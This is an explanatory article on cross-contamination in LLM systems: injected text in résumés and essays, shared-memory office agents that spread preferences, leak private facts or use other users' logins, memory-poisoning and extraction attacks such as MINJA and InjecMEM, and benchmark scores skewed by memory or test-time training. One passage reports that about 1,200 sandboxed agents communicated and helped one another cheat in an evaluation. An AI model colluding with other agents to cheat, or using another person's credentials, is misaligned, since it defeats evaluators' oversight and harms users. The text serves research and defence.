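An employer with one vacancy still has to compare the applicants, but the model doesn't have to see them together. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had models score each résumé alone against the requirements of the job. Ordinary software then compared the scores:

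D(i, j) = sign(s_i − s_j),

where s_i and s_j are the two applicants' scores. D is positive if applicant *i* scores higher. No applicant's text can lower another's score, and the order of the résumés has no effect. An applicant's place still depends on who else applies, as it should in a contest.

But applicants can still raise their own scores, which in a contest is enough to take someone else's place. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 100 school essays separately, with and without an injected sentence. The sentence raised grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2 points.

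Honest differences in style can also change results. Chen and Xiao rewrote résumés without changing the candidates' qualifications, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or polishing the prose. This changed 28–46% of the pairwise decisions, depending on the model, even though each résumé was scored alone. The models were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and the candidates were invented, so the rates may differ in real hiring.

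Employers who use separate scores therefore also need to check what goes into each one. Zhang and colleagues' detectors look for text that software can extract from a résumé but a human reader can't see, so they can find hidden keywords and commands but not praise printed openly on the page. To deal with visible praise, Baxi and colleagues recommend relying on verifiable facts instead of applicants' descriptions of themselves, and having people review the cases close to the cut-off.

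## A workplace agent that serves many people

An instruction hidden in a résumé affects the applicants whose texts are in the same prompt, but when an agent keeps notes for a whole office, one person's words can affect a colleague's answer weeks later. Usually nobody intends this. For example, one user mentions a preference, and the agent stores it and later follows it when answering someone who doesn't share it.

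### Write, read and answer

Yang and colleagues, in *No Attacker Needed*, describe such an agent as a loop of three operations. Suppose user u sends request x when the shared state is S_t. The agent reads from the state, answers, and writes to the state:

z = R(S_t, u, x)

(y, a) = f(u, x, z)

S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u, x, y, a)

R, f and W are the reading, answering and writing operations. The stored material the agent retrieves for this request is z, the reply is y, and a stands for any actions, such as a database query.

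In the hospital agent that miscounted patients, W stored user B's explanation that "last year" meant the past 12 months. When user C later asked about "last year", R retrieved this explanation and f applied it, so C got 2 instead of 0. C could not have known from the number alone that it was wrong.

B can influence C only through z. If R returned only records of C's own requests, nothing B wrote could change C's answer. But C would also lose anything useful that colleagues had taught the agent.

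### Harmless requests that change later answers

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues ran each later request twice, once with the earlier user's interaction in the shared state and once without it. They used GPT-4o in two kinds of agent. The first answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and keeps past questions and their code as examples. They tested it on two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second helps a team on the messaging service Slack, and its shared state is its whole conversation history.

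They wrote 34 requests that were reasonable for the person who made them but could mislead the agent later. The requests fall into three types:

- Semantic: a user asks for the most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. A later user who asks for the most frequent lab tests gets a list that includes cultures.
- Transformation: a user asks how often a patient visited the hospital and wants only "zero" or "nonzero" as the answer. A later user asks about another patient and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
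- Procedural: a user has the agent count Slack messages but skip those with links, which are usually automated. A later user asks for a ranking by total messages, and the agent skips them again.

The table shows the share of later answers that changed. The last column shows that share when a filter cleaned each interaction before storage.

| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types | All types, cleaned |
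|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that were related to the earlier request and that the agent got right without it. In the hospital tests, the memory held only five records, and the agent retrieved the four most similar to each question. A random choice of four would have included the misleading record 80% of the time. In a store with thousands of records, the agent would have many more to choose from.

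People can also disagree about whether a change is an error. One of the Slack users told the agent, "In our workspace, the #general channel is reserved for official announcements only." The agent later posted another user's survey in a different channel, which the study counts as contamination because the task called for the channel with the most members. A new employee told the same thing might have done the same. The agent's mistake was to treat one user's statement as a workplace rule without checking whether that user had the authority to set one.

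The hospital cases are clearer, and many of the errors would be hard to notice. On eICU, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of the failures and no answer in the other 2%. On MIMIC-III, it gave no answer in 41% of failures. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complex structure, which makes altered code more likely to break.

### Why cleaning the text is not enough

The filter, a second use of GPT-4o, rewrote each interaction to keep the basic task and remove the user's own definitions, formats and working methods. If it couldn't safely separate the task from these details, it stored nothing.

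The filter worked well on Slack, where the state was conversation. The fall from 57% to 6% also suggests that random variation between runs explains little of the original 57%. The filter worked less well on the hospital databases because the stored records included code. One user had asked for the change in a patient's breathing rate and wanted only its size, with no plus or minus sign. The filter removed that preference from the question but left code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest. A later user asked for the change between the first and last values and got 26 instead of −1.

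A rounding rule is usually a single function in the code, so a better filter might find and remove it. A working method is harder to remove because it can determine which tables the code joins and in what order. Cleaning reduced procedural contamination only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could store a cleaned description of the task and write new code each time, though this would save less time than using stored examples.

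### Who may see what

Shared state can also reveal one user's private information to another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that helps a research group with experiments. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for studying crystals and writes them into a common playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished project. The agent stored the methods because they improved its work, and it had no way to mark them as private.

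Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives the information and why. It may be proper to tell the personnel department about an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this idea, with 265 invented workplace scenarios such as assigning tasks or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Each fact in a scenario has two labels, one for whether the task properly calls for it and one for which users may see it.

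The benchmark's labels involve judgement, so an agent that disagrees with them is not always clearly wrong. People whom Gupta and colleagues asked to check the labels agreed with 86.5% of those about proper use and 80.6% of those about who may see a fact.

They tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in three arrangements. In the first, a single agent held everybody's information. In the other two, each user had a separate agent, and these agents exchanged messages either through a coordinator or directly. All the agents had strict instructions to protect privacy. The table gives averages over the eight models.

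| Arrangement | Improper facts that the agents used or passed on | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 36.8% | 100% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents, direct messages | 19.0% | 16.3% | 53.4% |

The 100% follows from the definition, because every user talks to an agent that holds all the facts. It doesn't mean the agent told everyone everything. The leak figures count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate in a single run would be lower.

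Separate agents leaked less but completed fewer tasks, although every task could be solved without revealing any private facts. The best model in the direct arrangement, Fable 5.1, completed 71.1% of tasks correctly, compared with 83.3% as a single agent. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the privacy gain to the agents sharing less information of any kind.

In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mentioned private facts that had nothing to do with the task (0.2%), but it disclosed 35.7% of the private details, such as the reason for an absence, that came attached to a useful fact. It also used 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision.

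Gupta and colleagues then gave each of the separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents a private memory store and added one that they all shared. The share of needed facts that the agents found rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. The agents also sent fewer messages, and fewer improper facts leaked through them, so an organisation that monitored only the messages would have seen an improvement. But agents wrote many facts into stores that the wrong users' agents could read. Hidden facts reached the wrong user's messages or memory in 36–50% of cases, up from 15–28% without memory. The ranges cover instructions of different strength.

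### Another user's password

Some of what an agent stores gives it the power to act. If the agent keeps a password from a session with Alice and retrieves it while serving Bob, it might change Alice's flight instead of Bob's. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of another.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with shared memory in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 invented users who have accounts for shopping, email and payments. They pooled 763 of these users' past logins in one memory and had the agent retrieve five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, those notes included another user's login. Across 54 versions of the memory and search method, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user brought it to zero.

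The agents rarely acted on these logins. DeepSeek Flash never used another user's account in 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and did so in three of 60 runs when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs.

So and colleagues then made mistakes much more likely by removing the user's own login for one app and putting another user's in its place, under a heading that presented it as the current user's record. All seven models they tested used the wrong account in 80–94% of runs and changed something in it in up to 43% of runs. Putting the user's own login back alongside the other user's reduced misuse by DeepSeek from 31 of 35 runs to one, and by Sonnet from 31 to none.

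They separate three events, which gives a simple formula for the risk:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse | exposure) × P(change | misuse).

For Sonnet in the difficult situation, exposure was certain, misuse occurred in 31 of 35 runs, and 15 of those 31 changed the victim's account. The account was therefore changed in about 43% of runs (1 × 31/35 × 15/31). In the pooled memory, exposure was also common but almost never led to misuse. A test that only counts how often private material enters a prompt would not show this difference. Counting only account changes also leaves out some harm, such as reading a stranger's email.

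The wording of the stored note had a large effect on misuse. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the wrong account.

| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's record, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| The same, with an instruction to use only the requester's logins | 13 | 25 | 18 |
| The same, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 |
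| A note on an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| A note on an earlier session "for" a named person | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the sentence names the owner. Over all seven models and two sets of tasks, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. It also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models were not just matching a name to a similar username. But when the memory held only the user's own logins, the models completed three to five fewer tasks with notes of this kind than with no memory.

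Naming the owner in the text helps only if the name is correct. When So and colleagues labelled another person's login with the current user's name, DeepSeek used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. So and colleagues therefore recommend that the software take the owner's name from the authenticated session, and that operators keep separate stores as the main protection.

Checking whether the agent completed its task would miss some of this misuse. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's own check while using somebody else's account. In one, DeepSeek bought the earbuds the user asked for and paid with the other person's saved card.

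### Attacks through memory

A malicious user can exploit the same loop. An instruction injected into a prompt normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, but one that W has stored can affect anyone for whom R later retrieves it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a check on a single conversation can't cover both the injection and its effect, because the agent may store the text weeks before acting on it.

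In an attack called MINJA, the attacker can't access the agent's memory and only sends it queries, as any user could. The queries lead the agent to write a harmful record to its own memory. It then retrieves that record when a victim asks about the same subject. MURMUR covers agents that serve a group in one continuing conversation, where an attacker's messages remain visible to the agent and can affect what it does for other members.

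A stored attack has an effect only if the agent retrieves it. Lin and colleagues cite a test of a third method, InjecMEM, which succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the agent retrieved the planted record, but in only 35.6% of all cases. The agent must therefore have retrieved the record less than half the time. Success rates that leave out this step overstate the danger. Yang and colleagues' test has a similar limitation, because its small memory made retrieval of the misleading record almost certain.

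Attackers can read an agent's memory as well as write to it. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues designed prompts that extract private records of earlier users' interactions from an agent. Their attacker could see only the agent's replies, just like an ordinary user.

### What colleagues can usefully share

Separate stores would prevent most of these problems, but every user's agent would have to learn everything for itself. An employee who has worked out how to book a trip on an awkward website could save colleagues the same trouble. Their flights and hotels may differ, but the steps are the same.

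*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system built on this distinction. Each user has a separate agent and a private list of preferences. The agents also extract general lessons from completed tasks and put them in a common pool. A lesson may be to look up the user's preferred naming style before writing code, but it is supposed to leave out the first user's preferred style. The software, not the model, determines whose preferences an agent can search, so an agent can't request another user's.

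Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with agents that learned only from their own user. They also tried a version that shared preferences as well as lessons, with labels showing where each preference came from. The table gives success rates or scores out of 100 for Qwen3.6-27B, and the range of gains across the four models they tested.

| Test | Own memory only | Shared lessons (ShareMem) | Shared lessons and preferences | Gain from ShareMem, four models |
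|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on real websites (Mind2Web) | 43.1 | 47.2 | not tested | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| Deliveries, shopping and travel (VitaBench 2.0) | 26.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Following a user's coding rules (MemoryCode) | 66.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 0.2 to 2.9 |

The gains from sharing are modest, and the largest came on Mind2Web, in a test that favoured sharing. Hu and colleagues removed each user's own experience with the website being tested, so direct experience with it could come only from other users. They found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience. On VitaBench, access to the user's own preferences helped far more than sharing, raising Qwen's success rate from 7.0% to 26.9%.

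Pooling preferences as well gave every model a lower average score than ShareMem on both tests that included this setup. On MemoryCode, Gemma 4 scored 50.1 with pooled preferences and 56.9 with only the user's own preferences and no lessons. The labels evidently did not stop other people's preferences from interfering. This agrees with So and colleagues' finding that some models make little use of an owner's name in a tag.

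A lesson can still include a user's preference. The Slack user's habit of skipping messages with links is a working method, but an agent could easily mistake it for a general lesson about counting. ShareMem instructs a language model to separate general lessons from preferences, as Yang and colleagues' filter also had to do. On the hospital databases, working methods were the hardest thing for that filter to remove.

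### Enforcing the boundary

The simplest rule about access is that the reading operation may return only records the current user is allowed to see. Lin and colleagues write it as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

where q is the query, π is the person asking, M is the memory and scope(m) is the set of people who may use record m. A private note has one person in its scope, and a note for a project has all the project's members.

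An ordinary memory search doesn't follow this rule by itself, because it picks the records whose wording is most similar to the request, whoever wrote them. Lin and colleagues summarise *MemLeak*, a 2026 experiment by Mudgal and colleagues in which a search of a pooled memory returned other users' entries. Developers could prevent this by dividing the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before the model sees it. These measures work outside the model, so they don't depend on its judgement.

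Access rules work only if every route to the data applies them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service, MemClaw, in which each record had an identification number. A customer's agents could belong to different groups, each with narrower access rules. But when an agent requested a record by its number, the software checked only that the record belonged to the same customer, even though it also had the agent's identity. An agent with the number could therefore read a record that the rules were meant to keep from it.

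Existing tools divide memory in different ways. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, the coding agent Claude Code keeps lasting notes in files, while LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, separates the saved state of one conversation from stores that several conversations can use. A company that builds a team assistant on such a toolkit still has to decide whose conversations share a store.

Access rules would not have helped user C, who might have had every right to read B's record. The agent also needed to know that B's definition applied only to B's question. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, suggest examining six properties of any stored item. For the definition of "last year", this means asking:

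- Authority: what permits the definition to affect an answer?
- Scope: does it apply to B, to B's department or to everyone?
- Mutability: can somebody revise it, or does it expire?
- Provenance: who supplied it, and when?
- Recoverability: can the operator find and correct the answers that relied on it?
- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference or a rule that the agent must follow?

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such items than on how to govern them or undo their effects.

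### Making a shared agent forget

A user may ask the agent to delete something after it has spread into other notes. *GateMem* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,218 questions to agents in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households, where people's permissions change and some ask the agent to forget things. The score is

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F),

where U is the share of proper requests that the agent answers correctly, A is the share of access tests it fails, and F is the share of deletion tests it fails. An agent with U = 0.9, A = 0.2 and F = 0.3 scores only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that tells everyone everything.

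No method in the benchmark did well on all three measures. Putting the entire history in the prompt often gave the best score, but it used many tokens. Methods that retrieved selected records used fewer tokens in some settings, but still revealed information that the user wasn't allowed to see or that someone had asked the agent to delete. The tests covered only the agent's replies, so a perfect result would not prove that the data had been deleted from every file and backup.

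Thorough deletion can also destroy useful memories. Lin and colleagues' system, LinEra, records the sources of every summary and makes the summary unreadable when a user deletes any of its sources. In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the summaries when each covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four messages. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the long summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short ones. If an office agent summarises a whole team's week in one note, a single member's deletion request could erase that note for everyone.

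## Benchmarks whose test items influence one another

An agent that carries notes from one user to the next can also carry them from one test question to the next, which makes its test score harder to interpret. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a system's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Researchers normally treat each answer as a separate measurement, so they expect chance errors, including those caused by server load, to average out over many questions.

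Some benchmarks require this separation. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests, barred systems that share information across test examples. It also barred developers from using the unlabelled test questions to build their systems. Researchers have since proposed methods that deliberately learn from the test questions. Agents that search the web can also influence later test runs without anyone intending it.

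### How many separate answers a score rests on

Suppose a benchmark has n questions in groups of m, for example 25 questions about each of 40 texts. Each answer's score has variance σ², any two answers in the same group have correlation r, and answers in different groups are unrelated. The variance of the average score is then

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The term (m − 1)r appears because each answer is correlated with the m − 1 others in its group. Separate answers would give the same variance if there were only

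n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

of them. This number is the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits the correction to Kish's work on survey sampling.

With 1,000 questions in groups of 25 and r = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the questions count as about 294 independent questions. If the score is 75%, the 95% margin of error grows from ±2.7 to ±4.9 percentage points. The effective number of questions ranges from 1,000 when r = 0 to 40, the number of groups, when r = 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correction from the results.

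The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions built from each rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896, so about 40 questions carried as much information as one independent question, and the effective sample was about 130. Accounting for the correlation widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and three leading models whose scores were within a point of each other could no longer be told apart.

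Safety tests have the same problem when they find nothing wrong. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 separate prompts have a 5% chance of missing this entirely, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with r = 0.1, they count as about 88, and the chance of seeing no harmful answer rises to roughly 41%. (This is an approximation, because the formula corrects a variance and not the probability of a zero.)

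### Influence can shift the whole score

Answers can be correlated without influencing each other. A model that misunderstands one maintenance rule may get all 45 questions about it wrong even if it sees each question alone. The score is then still right on average, but it is less precise than it looks. Testing more rules would make it more precise.

Influence between questions can also change the average score. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly when it sees each one separately, and hints from other questions raise this to 78%. With an effective sample of 294, the margin is ±4.7 points, so the interval runs from about 73% to 83% and includes 75%. With ten times as many questions, the margin shrinks to ±1.5 points and the interval no longer includes 75%. The larger benchmark narrows the interval but does not reduce the 3-point error, if the score is meant to estimate how the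 model handles a single question.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit in benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. A judge that tends to overrate a particular system does so across the whole benchmark, so only adding judges, not questions, reduces the error. When questions influence one another, the equivalent remedy is to change what appears alongside each question in the system's input.

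### Traces left by earlier test runs

A benchmark's test items can also influence one another through the public web. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and agents search the web to answer them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that during its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some shopping sites automatically turned agents' search queries into permanent public pages, which later agents can find.

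For example, an agent might search an online shop's website for a novelist who taught chess in Lisbon. The shop has no matching product, but its software creates a page with those words in the address. An agent working on the same question months later may find the page and learn how an earlier agent interpreted a clue. At least one agent noticed such pages and correctly concluded that other agents had searched for the answer to the same puzzle.

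Each attempt at a question counts as a case here, because earlier attempts can leave traces on the web that affect later ones. Even a trace that doesn't contain the answer can affect a later agent. It might suggest a useful way to break the question down, mislead the agent by repeating a wrong guess, or reveal that the question belongs to a test. Because traces accumulate, a model tested in December may search a different web from one tested in January, even if the questions stay the same.

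Anthropic's account also covers a separate problem, answers to the benchmark that had leaked onto the web. These leaks did change the published scores, but only slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the corrections:

- With a single agent, an improved check found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.
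- With several agents working together on each question, the check found 11 such solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Each correction amounts to three questions out of 1,266, far less than the margin of error of about two points. Search traces don't appear in the list of corrections. Anthropic showed that the traces exist and that agents can recognise them, but not that they changed any score.

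Measuring the effect of search phrases left by earlier agents would be harder than correcting for a leak. A reviewer who reads an agent's transcript can see that it opened an answer key, but not whether one of those phrases changed its plan. Blocking known addresses doesn't help with pages that the next test run will create. Testers could prevent both kinds of influence by having agents search a fixed copy of the web, but the test would be less realistic.

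Agents can also influence each other directly. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated and helped one another cheat during an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI had meant its agents to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### Training on the test questions by majority vote

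Some systems learn from the test questions by design. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a language model trains on the questions of a benchmark without seeing the correct answers. It is a form of transductive inference, like the classifiers that adapt to a batch of images. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers to each question, with some randomness so that they differ.
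2. The software takes the most common final answer as a provisional label.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the label and 0 to the others. (To save computation, it trains on only 32 of the 64.)
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded answers become more likely.
5. It repeats the process with the updated model, 10 times for the MATH-500 benchmark and 80 times for the much smaller AIME 2024.

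Zuo and colleagues then tested the model on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training on each benchmark. The first three contain maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
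| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A model can learn from its own majority vote even when the vote is often wrong, because a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten attempts give 7 twice, 12 once and seven other wrong answers once each. The software takes 7 as the label, so it wrongly rewards the two 7s and wrongly gives nothing to the 12. It correctly gives nothing to the other seven attempts, so seven of the ten rewards are right. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

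The example also shows the limit of this explanation, because the training still makes 7 more likely on that question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes with each round, and proposes checking answers with outside tools before rewarding them. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the majority is strong, and otherwise mainly teaches the model which answers to avoid.

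Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in majority votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, a small sample may produce the wrong majority by bad luck, and more samples would help. If the percentages are reversed, more samples make the wrong majority more likely. They conclude that a developer generally can't detect the reversed case without outside information. Their method therefore deals with the effects of bad luck, by making training more cautious on questions where the vote is unreliable. It equalled or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

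### What the TTRL gains measure

A model trained this way has practised every question it is tested on, so its gain on a question could come partly from practising that question and partly from practising the others. Zuo and colleagues did not separate the two, but some of their results suggest that the other questions contribute. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also substantially improved its scores on the other benchmarks.

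Their tests of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on MATH-500 offer a further hint. When they trained it separately on each of the five difficulty levels, it reached 71–76% on the three easier levels, but only 59% and 39% on the two hardest. Training on all levels together gave 73% overall, which is more than separate training achieved overall unless the hard levels are a tiny part of the benchmark. Other differences between the runs, such as the amount of training, might explain some of this gap.

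Some of the gains probably also came from the small model learning to finish its answers, not from better mathematics. Before training, it solved only 26% of the easiest problems but 33% of those at the second-hardest level, so it must often have failed for reasons other than difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072 limit, and training shortened them to 624.

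Zuo and colleagues compared their method, TTRL, with training on the correct answers to MATH-500, which would normally count as cheating, and found that TTRL came close to the same score. They present this as evidence that the method works well. It also means that a TTRL score shouldn't be ranked against the score of a model that saw each question once.

Developers also have to choose settings such as the number of rounds and the randomness of the answers, and poor choices made training fail on AIME 2024. A developer who picks the settings with the highest test score is using the answer key, even though the training itself doesn't use it.

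### Notes carried from question to question

A system can also learn during a test without changing the model's weights. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a page of notes that it revised after every question:

y_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

M_{i+1} = Cur(M_i, x_i, y_i)

Here x_i is question *i*, M_i is the current notes and y_i is the answer. Gen is the model answering with the notes in its prompt, and Cur is the same model deciding what to keep, correct or delete in the notes. The model doesn't see the correct answers, so it has to judge whether a solution worked. In another version, the software first retrieves the three most similar earlier questions with the model's answers, and the model updates its notes before it answers.

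The largest gain was on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries all the combinations. It saved the program in its notes and used it on the remaining puzzles.

Suzgun and colleagues also ran the system with permanently empty notes. This comparison matters because their prompt included new instructions on solving problems and writing code, which could help even without memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the version with retrieval.

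| Test and model | Plain prompt | New instructions, empty notes | New instructions, notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Completing equations, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Completing equations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| AIME 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
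| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |

On the AIME problems, Claude's score rose by 34 points, but 23 of those came from the new instructions. GPT-4o's notes added less than a point there. On Game of 24, GPT-4o's notes added 80 points, while Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and gained little. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse with notes than without on AIME 2024 (13.3% against 20.0%, or two fewer problems out of 30). Suzgun and colleagues explain that weaker models produce too few correct solutions to fill the notes with anything useful. They also warn that a mistaken method can spread to later questions just as a good one can.

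Such a system's score depends on the length of the test. Suppose an agent solves 19% of puzzles until it finds the right program, finds it while working on the fifth puzzle, and solves every puzzle after that. It would score about 96% on a test of 100 puzzles but about 60% on a test of ten. A user with a single puzzle would have a 19% chance of getting it solved, which neither score reflects.

### The order of the questions

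When an agent keeps memory from one question to the next, the order of the questions can change its score and sometimes which method ranks first. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) used five learning tasks to compare agents that revise their own written skills and memory. With the same tasks, settings and random seeds, a method called SkillOpt ranked first in the original order, SkillBoost in the reverse order, and Consolidated Memory in another fixed order.

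In most cases the effect is smaller. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) estimated it for an agent that performs household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld. Task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points to the score, and randomness in the model's output contributed 1.1. If the two sources are independent, order caused about 73% of the variance between runs. A researcher who repeated the test several times in the same order would therefore miss most of that variance.

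*Speculate with Memory* (2026) supports the view that memory causes these order effects. It measured how accurately a system predicted an agent's next steps on six benchmarks, with the items in each benchmark presented in three different orders. Without memory, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on five benchmarks and by at most 1.6 points on the sixth. With memory, order mattered more on some benchmarks, and the best type of memory sometimes changed with the order. But the best memory setting beat no memory in every order, so the conclusion that memory helps can hold even when the ranking of memory types depends on the order.

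Kaur's rule for counting trials shows why one long run is weak evidence about such a system. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous replies, Kaur counts them as one trial. An independent repetition has to start again with no shared state. By the same reasoning, an agent that carries notes through 1,000 questions gives 1,000 answers but only one example of how its learning can turn out.

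Getting more examples takes a lot of computation and time. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) proposes a fuller set of tests for systems with memory, but most of its experiments use a single order, because every new order means repeating the whole sequence. The questions also can't be run in parallel, since each one relies on notes from earlier questions.

### When the score is legitimate

Users also arrive one after another, and a company may want an assistant that learns from their questions. A test that resets the memory each time would underestimate such an assistant. A score with memory fairly predicts performance if the assistant will face a similar stream of cases and get similar feedback on whether its answers were right. A benchmark of near-identical tasks, such as a hundred Game of 24 puzzles in a row, may exaggerate what memory adds in an office where tasks vary more. If the cases come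 from different users, carrying notes between them can contaminate answers or reveal private information, and a benchmark score doesn't measure either problem.

The meaning of a score depends heavily on the feedback the system receives. Dynamic Cheatsheet gets none, but *Evo-Memory* (2025), which turns standard benchmarks into streams, uses the correctness of each answer as feedback. Such feedback is realistic for a programming agent that can run tests, but not for an assistant whose users rarely report mistakes.

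Training on the test questions is legitimate when those are the only questions the model has to answer. An organisation with 10,000 unlabelled problems and time to spare can train a model on all of them before it answers, so the score after training is the right forecast of how well it will do. Someone who sends one question and expects a reply within seconds needs to know how well the model does on questions it hasn't trained on.

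Anyone who publishes a score from a system that learns during the test should therefore report:

- The order of the questions, how the researchers chose it, and how much the score varies across several orders.
- The number of questions the system had seen before each answer, and the number of times it went through the set. A graph of accuracy against position shows whether the system was still improving when the test ended.
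- The score with memory reset before every question and everything else unchanged, including the instructions. For a system that changes its weights, this means restoring the original weights.
- Any feedback the system received, and whether the researchers used correct answers to choose its settings.
- The score on new questions after learning has stopped. *Is One Score Enough?* measures this at several points in the stream, and also returns to earlier tasks to see whether the system has forgotten how to do them.

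A short report of GPT-4o's accuracy on Game of 24 would give 99% over 100 puzzles in one order, with no feedback, and 19% with empty notes. A company with a steady supply of such puzzles can plan on 99% if its agent also finds the program that solves them early.

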